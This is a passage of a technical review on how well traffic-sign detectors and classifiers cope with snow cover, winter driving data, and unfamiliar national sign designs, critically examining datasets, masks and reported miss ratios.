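Object detectors also struggle with partly hidden objects. Pegoraro and Pflugfelder (2020) studied the detection of objects through foliage in *The Problem of Fragmented Occlusion in Object Detection*, and they describe it as much harder than detection under ordinary partial occlusion. Training on suitable images clearly improved detection where the foliage broke up the view slightly. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) describes a method that merges video frames before classification and cuts the error rate by 68% for images with 90% of the object hidden. The method relies on different parts of the object being visible in different frames, so it would not help with snow stuck to a sign.

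The mask labelled "snow" in the vehicle study models flakes in the air better than it models snow cover. A solid crust is more like the sliding-edge or block masks, which networks handle better. Partly melted snow or a spatter of sleet may fall between the two, and a single storm could produce the whole range.

The vehicle study also shows that a robustness score can mislead. When van Woerden and colleagues trained the last layer of one network on clear vehicle pictures, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 84.0%, while its robustness score for the dots fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying accuracy on clear pictures by the robustness score gives an average accuracy of about 30% both before and after the training. The training helped when little of the vehicle was covered and hurt at some higher levels. With 30% covered, for example, the network got 49.1% right before the training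 and 43.1% after. Engineers who adapt a general network to clear summer photographs of signs could likewise get a better test score but worse results under moderate cover.

### Covers designed to cause errors

The experiments so far placed the cover at random or by a fixed rule. The workshop study *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead used plausible-looking shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions designed to make sign classifiers fail. It tested specialized sign networks and general ones on two sign datasets. Networks with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to straighten and rescale the image before classification, were the most robust, especially to changes in lighting.

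A light shadow leaves every stroke of a digit visible, so the errors it causes come mostly from the model's unfamiliarity with shadows, while an obstruction may also remove information. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2025) places snow-shaped masks where they will cause errors, so its results measure a worst case rather than how often natural snow would have that effect.

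### How a mask differs from snow cover

A typical mask differs from a real crust of snow in at least eight ways. The right-hand column is inferred from how snow sticks and melts, since the studies above did not measure it.

| Feature | Typical mask | Snow on a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share covered | The researcher sets it | The weather sets it, and someone has to estimate it afterwards |
| Position | Random, or growing from one edge | Depends on the wind and the angle of the plate |
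| Edges | Straight and sharp | Ragged, often thinning out gradually |
| Colour | Grey, black or a pasted object | White to grey, like the pale parts of many signs |
| Translucency | None | Thin snow lets dark strokes show through |
| Outline | Often still visible, and the sign already located | Partly or wholly hidden |
| Background | The original clear-weather scene | White verge, white trees, flat light |
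| Neighbouring signs | Covered independently | Covered by the same wind |

The colour of the covering may affect recognition. A black square on the left of an 8 is visibly not part of the sign, so a network could learn that it hides something. White snow nearly matches a sign's white field, so nothing in the image shows that part of the digit is missing. Results from Kassaw and colleagues weakly support this. When more than half the object was hidden, white boxes reduced accuracy more than black ones in 12 of the 14 network versions they compared. Their objects weren't mostly white, so the effect on speed-limit signs could be larger.

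An opaque mask, by contrast, exaggerates the loss, because thin snow is translucent and would leave some of the deleted strokes faintly visible. The effect of sharp edges is harder to judge, because they add straight lines that a network might process as part of the symbol but also make the cover easier to tell apart from the sign.

Losing the outline mainly affects detection. Classification tests such as the one by Dineley and colleagues start from a sign whose position is already annotated. On the road, a detector may miss a round sign if snow covers its red ring and the trees behind it are white, so the sign never reaches the classifier. Experiments that mask already located signs don't measure this failure. They also leave the green verge in the image, which a classifier may have learned to use.

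Finally, these experiments mask each sign independently. Suppose snow makes 30% of signs unreadable and a road repeats its speed limit on three signs. If each sign were covered independently, a car would miss all three 2.7% of the time. But signs along a straight road face the same way, so wind-blown snow may cover all three at once, and the figure could approach 30%. Accuracy per image is the same in both cases, so researchers have to test whole stretches of road to see the difference.

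### A test that would validate the stand-in

Kassaw and colleagues have come closest to checking artificial cover against real cover, though they used general objects rather than traffic signs. They tested the same 14 network versions on photographs with real obstructions and on clear photographs with pasted boxes, textures, noise or cut-out objects. The networks ranked in much the same order under real and artificial cover. The exception was an early vision transformer, which came eighth on clear images and eleventh under heavy real cover, but last under every type of artificial cover.

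The accuracy levels agreed much less closely. Swin, the type of network that did best overall, was 89.1% accurate with nothing hidden. With more than half of the object hidden, its accuracy was 78.5% under black boxes, 72.2% under white boxes and 59.4% under real obstructions. With less than half hidden, the white and black boxes lowered its accuracy by less than 1 point, while real obstructions lowered it by 14 points.

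Some of this gap arose because the objects with real cover came from different and often more difficult scenes. In the smaller selection for the human volunteers, which excluded small and blurred pictures, the best network lost 17 points under heavy real cover instead of 30. Isolating the effect of the cover requires pictures of the same object in the same scene, with and without it.

This comparison is quite practical for signs. A researcher photographs a snow-covered sign, brushes the snow off, and photographs it again from the same spot a few minutes later, so that the light, white background and camera stay the same. Tracing the snow in the first photograph gives the mask m, and its colour gives s. The researcher then applies the formula to the second photograph to make an artificial version of the same cover, and runs a range of recognizers on the real and artificial versions. If the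 formula is a good stand-in, each recognizer should make the same errors on the same signs in both versions. Applying the same mask to a third photograph, taken in summer, would show how much the white background adds to the errors.

The researcher can then change one feature at a time, for example by making the traced mask grey, sharpening its edges, or replacing it with a rectangle of equal area at a random position. In *DomainVerse*, Hou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) simulated animals and vehicles on this principle, with occlusion in bands of 20 percentage points and weather as a separate setting. The real photographs could be graded as in *CF-YOLO* (2022), which describes 2,100 pictures of snowy scenes in four levels of difficulty according to how much of the objects the snow covers, though the labels are mostly for cars and pedestrians.

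A few hundred signs would be enough to find a moderate discrepancy. If a recognizer read 40 of 400 signs correctly only under the mask and 20 only under the snow, the two accuracies would differ by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, assuming the signs are independent. Signs from one storm are not independent, so 40 signs from each of ten storms would be better evidence than 400 from one storm. If the traced white masks reproduced the errors and the random grey rectangles did not, researchers could continue to simulate snow in software, but they would need a library of real snow shapes.

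## Photographs and recorded drives from real winters

The snow in photographs from a real winter is certain to be realistic. A camera on a Russian street in February records flakes, crusts, white verges and low sun together, in the proportions that occur naturally. However, researchers cannot control the snow, and they usually have no clear picture of the same sign from the same spot.

### Winter sign collections

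One of the first large collections of winter traffic signs was IceVisionSet, which researchers at Skoltech, a technical institute near Moscow, recorded from a car in early 2018. Two colour cameras took 30 frames a second while a lidar scanned the surroundings. According to *RVC published the world's first open "winter" dataset* (2019), an announcement from Up Great, the contest programme that used the collection, it has more than 600,000 images, over 20,000 of them with signs marked by hand. The weather varies less than one might expect from so many images. Skoltech lists twelve annotated sequences, with about 198,000 frames from only four days in February and March. At 30 frames a second, that is less than two hours of driving.

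The annotators flagged partly hidden signs and used the code "NA" for unofficial signs and signs they couldn't recognize. A sign covered in thick snow would presumably get that code, if the annotators noticed it.

The contest, called Ice Vision, ended in July 2019. *Recognition of Russian traffic signs in winter conditions* (Pavlov, Davletshin and colleagues, 2019) describes a final round in which each team had five hours to find the signs in 100,000 frames. Teams earned points for correct detections and lost 2 points for each false detection. The runners-up earned more points for correct detections than the winners (8,541 against 8,203), but finished behind them because they lost 1,228 points for false detections, while the winners lost 778.

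The winners trained their detector on general photographs, then on a larger set of Russian signs, and finally on the winter frames. Their software looked for signs in every third frame, linked the boxes into tracks, and averaged its predictions of the sign's type over each track. On held-back winter images, the detector had an average precision of 0.412 out of 1. The runners-up did worse on night frames than on day frames, partly because the cameras used short exposures at night to limit blur. Pavlov and colleagues give no summer scores and no scores by weather. The contest therefore shows how well detectors did in winter after training on winter images, but not how much less accurate they were because of winter conditions.

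Zhou, Zhan and Fu (2021), in *Learning Region-Based Attention Network for Traffic Sign Recognition*, built two benchmarks from IceVisionSet frames, one for detection and one for classification. They give the size as 5,806 images with 43,290 signs, but 5,806 counts only the training images, and the 1,452 test images bring the total to 7,258. Their best classifier correctly classified 93.57% of the test signs.

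Two choices made this test easier than reading signs on the road. Zhou and colleagues merged more than 130 types of Russian sign into nine broad groups, because many types had too few examples. All speed limits fall into one group, so mistaking a 30 for an 80 would still count as correct. The researchers also shuffled the video frames before setting aside a fifth of them for testing. If a sign appears in five of the sampled frames and one of those is in the test set, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set (1 − 0.2⁴). Most of the test signs therefore probably also appeared in the training set, filmed from slightly nearer or further away.

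The researchers trained four networks on the winter signs and, separately, on a German collection, with these accuracies:

| Network | German signs, 43 types | Russian winter signs, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| PFANet (their own design) | 97.21% | 93.57% |
| HRNet | 96.80% | 93.42% |
| MicroNet | 97.02% | 83.72% |
| Efficient CNN | 94.14% | 84.04% |

The top two networks differ by about 13 of the 8,709 winter test signs, which could easily be chance. MicroNet came second on the German signs but last on the winter ones, so a good score on one collection was a poor guide to the score on the other. The two networks that did badly in winter have under a million adjustable weights each, while the others have 19 million or more.

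The Quebec study is much smaller. In *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System in Snowy Environment Using Deep Learning* (early 2020s), Chehri, Chehri and Saadane gathered 600 pictures of signs partly covered by snow, 150 for each of four sign types, although the introduction mentions 20 types. They trained a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on 80% of the pictures and kept the rest for testing, but they report no test accuracy. Their only result is that the training loss, a measure of error on the training pictures, fell below 0.10 after about 5,150 steps. A network can achieve that by memorizing the 480 training pictures. The study used the right kind of sign, but it provides no evidence about how well a network reads a snow-covered sign it has never seen.

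These results are several years old. Researchers still use a newer Chinese collection, CCTSDB2021, which has 18,356 images. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) describes it as balanced across five sign sizes and six kinds of weather. The collection groups signs into only three categories (mandatory, prohibitory and warning), so, like the Russian benchmark, it can't test whether a system reads a speed limit correctly. *YOLO-CCA* (2024) describes a detector with an average precision of 86.9% on this collection, at a required overlap of one half. The paper also shows pictures of snow in which its detector finds signs that an older one, YOLOv7, misses, but these examples are hand-picked and can't provide a miss rate.

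### What differs besides the snow

All four networks that Zhou and colleagues tested scored lower on the Russian winter signs than on the German signs, and they attribute this to occlusion and the winter environment. But the two collections also differ in country, camera, time of day and number of categories. Sign size may matter more than any of these. About 66% of the winter signs are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 17% of the German ones.

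The detection results allow a rough estimate of how much sign size alone could affect the overall score. On the winter images, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 33.1 out of 100 for small signs, 71.5 for medium ones and 89.3 for large ones. Weighted by the share of each size in the winter collection, these scores average about 47, close to the reported overall score of 46.5. Weighted by the shares in the German collection, they average 66. A different mix of sizes could therefore change the overall score by almost 20 points even if the weather stayed the same.

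Researchers seldom film snow and clear weather on the same roads with the same camera. Snowy collections therefore tend to differ from clear ones in country, vehicle and season as well as weather, which makes the two hard to compare. Running a single model on several collections doesn't solve this problem, and often it isn't possible. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO*, for example, includes no such test because its Chinese, Bangladeshi and German collections divide signs into different categories.

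Photographs from the internet have the same weakness. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, tested detectors of everyday objects on 961 pictures of rain, snow and fog from web searches. A standard Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 37.4 on the ordinary test pictures and 25.1 on the bad-weather ones, a loss of a third. With a newer network for extracting image features, the scores were 45.6 and 37.8, a loss of about a sixth. The experiment resembles rare snow on the road because the researchers did not retrain the detectors on bad weather. However, someone who posts a picture of a snowed-in bicycle has probably chosen it for the snow, and the paper gives one score for all three kinds of weather. Mao and colleagues decided against simulated weather because processing can leave artefacts in the image. Their pictures are more realistic as a result, but they had no clear-weather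 pictures of the same scenes.

Traffic signs stay in place for years, so a car can film the same ones in October and January. *CF-YOLO* describes capturing matched snowy and snow-free pictures as "extremely difficult or nearly impossible". That is reasonable for its main subjects, cars and pedestrians, which will have moved by the time the snow melts, but it seems too pessimistic for signs.

Some existing collections come fairly close to this. A set of Russian sign images from Moscow State University contains frames from spring, autumn and winter, so researchers could compare seasons without changing the country or the sign designs. The winter extension of the *Brno Urban Dataset* adds three hours of driving in fresh snow in February 2021 to ten hours of earlier recordings. It is useful here mainly because the city is the same. However, its object labels come from a neural network, so scoring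 another network against them would partly measure how well the two agree, and a sign that both missed would not count as an error.

*ViSnow* has 294,000 images from traffic cameras in Montreal, taken in the winters of 2022 and 2023. Because the cameras are fixed, the scene stays almost constant while the weather changes, as the comparison requires. But the labels grade only the snow on the road and don't cover the signs. Suitable recordings for lane detection were so scarce that *SnowyLane* (2025) used a driving simulator instead, producing 60,000 frames with three depths of artificial snow.

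### Qualcomm's recordings from more than 60 countries

The August 2026 study by Lazar and colleagues at Qualcomm has far more material than any of these collections. The company's recordings contain about 142 million labelled objects, and the final test covers 221,068 sequences from over 2,500 hours of driving, an average of about 41 seconds each. At that average length, the 2,046 sequences in heavy snow would total roughly 23 hours.

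The researchers first tried to locate signs in three dimensions using the lidar points. This worked for cars and pedestrians but not for signs, because only a handful of laser pulses return from a sign more than 100 m away. Slight errors in the alignment or timing of the sensors also shifted the points off the sign in the image. The final design accumulates lidar points over several frames and projects them onto the camera image as two maps, one of distance and one of brightness. Before looking for signs, it shifts the image features towards the bright spots to correct small misalignments.

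With the camera alone, the detector's average precision was 0.62. Adding lidar raised it to 0.65, with the largest gain on small signs. Lazar and colleagues don't report how much lidar helped in snow.

The tracker links detections from successive frames by predicting each sign's next position with two motion models. One is suited to distant signs, which drift slowly in the image, and the other to signs close to the car, which grow rapidly. If the two predictions overlap, the tracker keeps the more certain one. It also fills short gaps in a track by interpolation.

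Further networks then classify each tracked sign by occlusion and readability. The occlusion classifier recognized 92% of the signs that were at least partly hidden, and 93% of the signs it labelled hidden were labelled correctly. It was much worse at estimating how much of a sign was hidden, and identified only 36% of the signs in the 75% occlusion category. The readability classifier recognized 93% of readable signs and 90% of unreadable ones. About 11% of the signs it labelled readable were unreadable. Both sets of results combine all weather conditions.

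The object miss ratio is the study's main result, and the researchers break it down by weather:

| Weather | Sequences | Object miss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 176,238 | 0.52% |
| Light rain | 26,898 | 0.38% |
| Moderate rain | 5,265 | 0.34% |
| Heavy rain | 1,271 | 0.44% |
| Light snow | 4,182 | 0.36% |
| Heavy snow | 2,046 | 0.27% |
| Fog | 1,629 | 0.72% |

Taken at face value, the system misses about half as large a share of signs in heavy snow as in clear weather. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Lazar and colleagues don't give the number of signs in each row, but they report a miss ratio of 0.29% for 11 sequences in violent rain. A ratio that low, with at least one miss, requires at least about 340 signs, or 31 per sequence. If the heavy-snow sequences have 30 signs each, the system missed about 166 of 61,000, and the standard error of the miss ratio is about 0.02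 percentage points. The standard error would be larger if a few bad drives account for most of the misses.

### Does slower driving explain the low figure?

Lazar and colleagues attribute the result to slower driving in bad weather. A slower car records more frames of each sign, which gives the detector and tracker more chances to find it. The miss ratios by road type fit this explanation, at 0.32% in towns, 0.66% on rural roads and 1.16% on motorways and other highways.

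Suppose each look at a sign has the same chance p of missing it, and the looks are independent. The chance of missing the sign on all n looks is then pⁿ. If snow leaves p unchanged, n has to grow by only 12% to bring the ratio from 0.52% down to 0.27%, and a car would get that many more looks by slowing from 50 to about 45 km/h.

However, snow presumably makes each look worse. If p is 30% in clear weather and 50% in heavy snow, n has to almost double, so the cars would have to drive at about half their usual speed. That is possible in a snowstorm, but the researchers publish neither the speeds nor the number of frames per sign. Drivers slow down in fog too, yet the miss ratio there is higher than in clear weather. The researchers attribute this to fog degrading both the camera and the lidar, which is plausible, but without the speeds, their explanation would fit a low ratio in snow and a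 high one in fog equally well.

The time of day is another possible cause. The system missed 0.67% of signs by day and 0.17% at night, when headlights make the reflective signs stand out against a dark background. Ignoring dusk and dawn, suppose that weather has no effect at all and that 30% of the signs in clear weather were recorded at night. The expected ratio is

0.3 × 0.17% + 0.7 × 0.67% = 0.52%.

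If 80% of the signs in heavy snow were recorded at night, the same calculation gives 0.27%, so the difference in the share of night driving would be enough to produce the whole result. A share of 80% is probably too high, but snow falls mostly in months with long nights, and a smaller difference combined with more town driving could have the same effect. Lazar and colleagues list weather, road type and hour only separately, so readers cannot compare heavy snow with clear weather on, say, town roads by day. They could settle much of the question by publishing a table that combines all three.

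### What counts as a missed sign

The accuracy of the miss ratio also depends on how complete the list of signs is. Annotators may leave out a snow-covered sign if they see only a white shape in front of white trees. Suppose a snowy road has 1,000 signs, of which snow completely covers 200. The system finds 798 of the 800 visible signs and none of the covered ones. The same detections give a miss ratio of 0.25% if the annotators list only the visible signs and 20.2% if they list all 1,000.

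Lazar and colleagues recognize this problem at night, when distant signs are hard to verify by hand, and they treat the night figure as a lower bound. They don't extend this caution to heavy snow, but it should apply there too. The list does include some hidden signs, since the occlusion labels go up to 100%, but many of these may be signs that a lorry blocked in one frame and that the annotators could see in the next. The lidar may also help with snow, since the annotators first labelled signs in the lidar data, where even a plate white with snow still has a shape and a height above the road.

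The paper is unclear on whether heavily hidden signs count towards the results. The researchers say they excluded signs whose defining features are not visible, but also that they evaluated all objects up to 200 m "without any filtering". The two statements may refer to different tests. Until that is clear, it is safest to read the 0.27% as the miss ratio for signs that annotators could identify in the recordings.

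A trained annotator also reviewed and corrected each label. The researchers don't specify whether similar software drafted the labels. If it did, reviewers might easily overlook a sign that the software had missed. Outsiders can't check for missed signs because the recordings belong to the company.

The study also didn't test whether the system named each sign's type or number correctly, so a low miss ratio doesn't mean that the system read the signs. A box around an 80 sign counts as a success even if snow hides the first digit. A box that first appears when the car is only 20 m from the sign might also count, although that would be too late to slow down for it. The ratio also excludes false alarms, and a detector can miss fewer signs by reporting more doubtful ones.

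One rule in the Qualcomm system could make it discard snow-covered signs. The back of a sign reflects little laser light, so when a sign returns a weak signal, the software changes its label from "front" to "back". A later step discards all backs as irrelevant to the driver. Snow on the face of a sign probably weakens the signal too, so the system could detect a snow-covered sign, which improves its miss ratio, and then discard it as a back. Lazar and colleagues don't test for this, but they could do so fairly easily with the sequences they already have.

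The tested system also may not work the same way in a moving car. The paper describes it as part of an automated vehicle that passes signs to the planning software, but several details fit software that labels recordings afterwards. Its three-dimensional detector combines ten lidar scans "from the future", which a live system does not have. Its tracker fills gaps between detections, which is easiest once the later detection is available. The researchers also mention the need for balanced "labels used for training" when they discuss the results by lighting. They never describe the system as an offline labelling tool, so this interpretation is a guess. If it is right, the 0.49% overall miss ratio measures how completely the software labels a finished recording, and a car that has to react at once would probably miss more.

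### Why many frames may not help

The tests on rendered snow produced much larger losses than the Qualcomm recordings. At the heaviest level of snow, for example, Ahmed and colleagues' detector missed 55% of the signs. The results are compatible because 55% is the miss rate in individual frames, while Qualcomm's figure is for signs that the system never found. If misses were independent between frames, a detector with a 55% miss rate would miss a sign in ten consecutive frames only 0.25% of the time.

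With a miss rate of 30% per frame, ten independent frames leave 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 signs in a million. But frames of the same sign are rarely independent. Signs differ in how difficult they are, and a difficult sign tends to stay difficult for the whole approach. If q is the miss rate per frame for a particular sign, the share of signs that the system never finds is the average of qⁿ over all signs. This is never lower than the average of q raised to the power n, and it can be far higher. In each row of the following invented example, the detector misses 30% of the signs in an average frame:

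| Miss rate per frame | Never found in 10 frames | Never found in 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every sign | 0.0006% | practically none |
| 10% for half the signs, 50% for the rest | 0.05% | practically none |
| 10% for three quarters, 90% for the rest | 8.7% | 0.0007% |
| 12.5% for four fifths, 100% for the rest | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, snow completely covers a fifth of the signs, so the system never finds them, however many frames the camera takes. The miss rate per frame alone does not distinguish this road from the one in the first row.

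Real figures suggest that the frames are strongly correlated. The Qualcomm detector missed 27% of sign appearances in individual frames on a selection of difficult drives, while its object miss ratio over the whole test was 0.49%. If frames were independent and each had a 27% chance of a miss, four would be enough to bring the chance of missing the sign in all of them down to about 0.5%. At 50 km/h, a car takes over 14 seconds to cover the last 200 m to a sign, so a camera that takes ten frames a second records more than 140 frames. By this estimate, those frames are equivalent to only about four independent ones. The comparison is crude because the two figures come from different sets of drives. If the detector missed fewer than 27% of appearances on ordinary drives, the equivalent number of independent frames would be even smaller.

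*Traffic sign detection*, a project page from the ViCoS computer-vision laboratory, suggests that combining several video frames can reduce errors due to large occlusions. This makes sense for a branch or a parked lorry, because the camera's angle changes as the car moves and the hidden part of the sign may come into view. Combining frames also works for falling flakes, but not for snow stuck to the sign.

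The same applies to the sign's type. The Ice Vision winners averaged their predictions over each track, which cancels errors that vary from frame to frame. But if a crust on the sign makes the network assign 60% probability to "30" and 40% to "80" in every frame, the average is still 60% for "30".

Slower driving therefore helps in falling snow but does little for covered signs, and the Qualcomm ratio can't separate the two. One remedy is to list the signs from a drive along the same roads in September. A sign covered by snow in January would still be on the list, so failing to detect it would count as a miss even if no annotator could find it in the winter video. Workers would have to remove from the list any signs that the road authority had taken down in between, but that is much less work than searching the winter video for snow-covered signs.

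## Tests across countries and sign designs

Snow is only one reason why a sign on the road may look different from the signs in the training images. The car may cross a border, a road authority may put up a new design, or years of sun may bleach the colours. In each of these pairs, both signs mean the same thing:

| What changes | Sign in the training images | Sign on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Pictogram | German ban on trucks with trailers, showing the whole truck | Austrian version, showing only a small part of the truck |
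| Colour | German warning triangle with a white field | Swedish warning triangle with a yellow field |
| Language | Red octagon with "STOP" in France | Red octagon with "ARRÊT" in Quebec |
| Redesign | Current Austrian motorcycle ban, with a rider | Proposed Austrian version, without a rider |
| Electronic display | Printed 80, with black digits on white | Motorway display with glowing digits on black |
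| Fading | No-overtaking sign with a red car beside a black one | The same sign after the red car has bleached to grey |
| Dirt | Clean 30 | 30 with mud closing the left side of the 3, so that it looks like an 8 |

The lamps in electronic displays switch on and off many times a second, so a short exposure may record only some of the digits, though the next frame may show the rest.

Except for fading and dirt, these changes leave the sign fully visible. If a network misreads a fully visible sign, the unfamiliar design is the likely cause, whereas snow cover also removes information.

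Tests on real roads can include both familiar sign types in new designs and sign types the recognizer never learned. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a recognizer that learned 41 types of Indian sign from night-time images. One of its four test videos comes from places where familiar types have unusual shapes, materials or lettering, and where there are also types outside the 41. The recognizer has no correct label for those types, so a single score for that video would combine its errors on unfamiliar designs with its errors on unfamiliar types.

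### Swapping only the pictogram

The designer Stefan Egger drew new traffic-sign pictograms for Austria, intending them to be easier for people to read. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) asked whether software could read them too, and whether a model trained on the old signs would still work on the new ones. The researchers had to make their own images because no photographs of the new signs existed.

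The test images came from 14 pictures of signs on Austrian motorways, half of them round prohibition signs and half triangular warnings. Software replaced the pictograms with the current Austrian, proposed Austrian or German versions of 24 sign types, matching the colours and perspective. It then added disturbances such as blur or rain and lowered the resolution to imitate distance. Each image had three versions that differed only in the pictogram, with even the rain streaks in the same places.

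The researchers trained 108 models, half using a small version of ResNet and half using a network designed for traffic signs. The table gives the accuracy of the traffic-sign network trained on images of all resolutions. The last two rows come from a preliminary experiment with mixed designs.

| Trained on | Tested on current Austrian | Tested on proposed Austrian | Tested on German |
|---|---|---|---|
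| Current Austrian | 98.9% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Proposed Austrian | not tested | 98.7% | 75.3% |
| German | 82.0% | 77.4% | 98.9% |
| Current Austrian and German | 98.7% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| All three | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

The models learned each of the three designs almost equally well, but lost 15 to 23 percentage points on a design they had not trained on. The ResNet models fell from about 98% to between 73% and 80%. Adding a second country's signs to the training set helped with the new design, but most of the loss remained until the training set included that design.

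A few sign types caused much of the fall in accuracy. Models trained on German signs recognized only 1.1% of the current Austrian signs that ban trucks with trailers, and often misclassified them as signs that ban all trucks. With 24 equally common types, failing completely on one lowers accuracy by about 4 points, so this type alone accounts for roughly a quarter of the 17-point fall. Models trained on both current designs labelled 93% of the images of the proposed "children" warning as cyclist crossings.

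Maletzky and colleagues mapped which pixels contributed most to each prediction. The models often relied on whatever part of a pictogram was enough to distinguish it from the other 23. On the pedestrian-crossing sign, for example, models trained on the current Austrian design used the walking figure and ignored the thin stripes on the road, while models trained on the other two designs used the stripes, which are bolder there. The researchers hypothesize that a model that relies on one such detail may fail when a designer redraws it.

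The models transferred better between German and current Austrian signs than between German and proposed Austrian signs, even though the proposed pictograms look more like the German ones to the human eye. The researchers have no explanation for this.

Only the pictogram changed, so the study gives strong evidence that the design caused the errors. It is weaker evidence of how large the loss would be in a car, because the test images came from only two source pictures, none of the 24 sign types was a speed limit, and production systems train on a wider range of signs.

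### TS-1M and tests that leave out a region

The TS-1M benchmark from Zhao and colleagues uses photographs of real signs from many countries. Its 1,267,558 images consist of about 975,000 originals and 293,000 altered copies. The alterations change an image's geometry, brightness or colour, or add blur or noise, but none adds snow. The 454 categories keep different speed limits separate but combine national designs that have the same meaning, so a network trained on TS-1M has to learn to give several designs the same label.

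The researchers compared 19 models from three families. Ten were ordinary classifiers, first trained on labelled photographs. Five were self-supervised networks, which first learned from unlabelled photographs, for example by filling in hidden patches. Four were vision-language models, first trained on pictures paired with text. All 19 were then trained further on traffic signs, a step known as fine-tuning.

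In the ordinary test, where the training and test images come from the same sources, CLIP, a vision-language model, scored 95.33% and ResNet50 scored 92.60%. The gap was wider on rare sign types (those with fewer than 40 test images), where CLIP scored 92.9% and ResNet50 scored 83.8%.

A leave-one-region-out test is meant to be harder. If D is the full set of training images, S is the part from the target dataset, and R is every other training image from the same region, the model trains only on

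D \ (S ∪ R),

which means everything in D except S and R. To test on Polish signs, for example, the researchers remove the Polish dataset and all other images from that region, fine-tune a new model on the rest, and score it on the Polish test images. They repeat this for every target and every model. The exception is the Mapillary dataset, which covers much of the world. For that target they remove only the dataset itself, so images of the same countries from other sources remain in training.

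The table shows two ordinary classifiers (ResNet50 and ConvNeXt), the best self-supervised network (SimMIM) and three vision-language models. All figures are percentages of signs classified correctly.

| Test images | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | SimMIM | CLIP | BLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Germany | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 95.9 |
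| Iran | 95.8 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| Turkey | 92.8 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 99.8 | 92.6 | 99.4 |
| Poland | 87.6 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 99.3 | 88.9 | 98.1 |
| Belgium | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| Russia | 98.1 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 97.5 |
| Slovenia | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| United States | 92.6 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Worldwide (Mapillary) | 85.5 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
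| Average over all ten, weighted by images | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 95.8 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| Ordinary test | 92.6 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| Crops under 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 89.3 |

CLIP had the highest accuracy of all 19 models on every target except Germany, where most models were close to 100%. On average it beat ResNet50 by 4.3 points, compared with 2.7 in the ordinary test.

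When a region is left out of training, ResNet50 scores about one point lower on that region's signs than on the ordinary test images, while CLIP scores half a point higher. Unfamiliarity with the signs can't have raised CLIP's score, so the regional images are probably easier than the ordinary ones, and these differences probably understate the effect of unfamiliarity. Measuring that effect requires testing two models on the same Polish images, one trained on Polish signs and one not. Zhao and colleagues don't report that comparison.

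The German scores are suspiciously high. ResNet50 scored 99.94%, supposedly without training on any German images. Maletzky and colleagues put the state of the art on the same benchmark in 2021 at 99.66%, achieved by a specialized network that had trained on it. German signs resemble those of neighbouring countries, but it would be surprising if a standard network made about a sixth as many errors without the benchmark's training images.

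One possible explanation is that copies of the German images remained in the training set. TS-1M draws on many public collections, and some of these may include images from the German benchmark without naming their source. It is also unclear which procedure produced the scores, because Zhao and colleagues also describe training every model on the standard TS-1M training set and using the regional images only as an outside test. If they did that, the models may have trained on signs from the same countries they were tested on. It seems safest to treat the regional scores as upper limits until someone repeats the experiment and checks for duplicate images.

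Even without duplicates, the TS-1M models would probably show smaller losses than those in the Austrian study, because they learned from many national designs and had already trained on large general collections of photographs. Their scores also give more weight to common signs, which may include many speed limits that look much the same across Europe, while the Austrian study weighted all 24 types equally.

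### Does learning from text explain CLIP's lead?

CLIP first learned from pictures with captions. It turns a picture x into a list of numbers f(x) and a text t into another list g(t). For each matching pair, training reduces the loss

L = −log [ exp(sim(f(x), g(t))/τ) / Σ exp(sim(f(x), g(t′))/τ) ],

where sim measures how similar two lists are, the sum runs over all the texts t′ in the comparison, and τ controls how strongly small differences count. The loss is low when a picture is closer to its own caption than to the others. To classify a sign, CLIP compares the picture with the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the name of each sign type, and chooses the closest.

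This could plausibly help with foreign designs. Captions use the word "motorcycle" for photographs with and without a rider, so CLIP may already treat the two as similar before it trains on any signs. An ordinary classifier's labels are numbers, which don't indicate that a ban on trucks is related to a ban on trucks with trailers. *TSCLIP* (2024), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, relied on CLIP's general knowledge. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly blended the new model with the original CLIP to preserve what CLIP had learned from captions.

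The TS-1M results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Architecture doesn't explain CLIP's lead, because the image-processing part of CLIP has the same architecture as the benchmark's plain Vision Transformer, which averaged only 91.3% across the ten targets. However, CLIP was also first trained on a far larger collection of web pictures. These may include signs from the excluded region, which was left out only during fine-tuning.

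BLIP's results are some evidence against a general benefit from text. Like CLIP, BLIP learned to match pictures with text, but its average was below ConvNeXt's, and in Turkey it scored 92.6% against CLIP's 99.8%. LLaVA, which processes images with a larger network from the CLIP family, came much closer to CLIP in Turkey, Poland and Iran. This suggests that something specific to CLIP's initial training matters, such as the choice of pictures.

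Changing the text had a surprisingly large effect on CLIP's accuracy. In this experiment, CLIP classified 6.6% of signs correctly before fine-tuning and 95.5% after fine-tuning on category names. Adding accurate descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule at test time reduced that to 67.4%, but when the same descriptions were also part of fine-tuning, accuracy was 95.8%. The model therefore seems to depend heavily on familiar wording, since accurate descriptions should not lower accuracy so much if it relied mainly on the meaning of the text.

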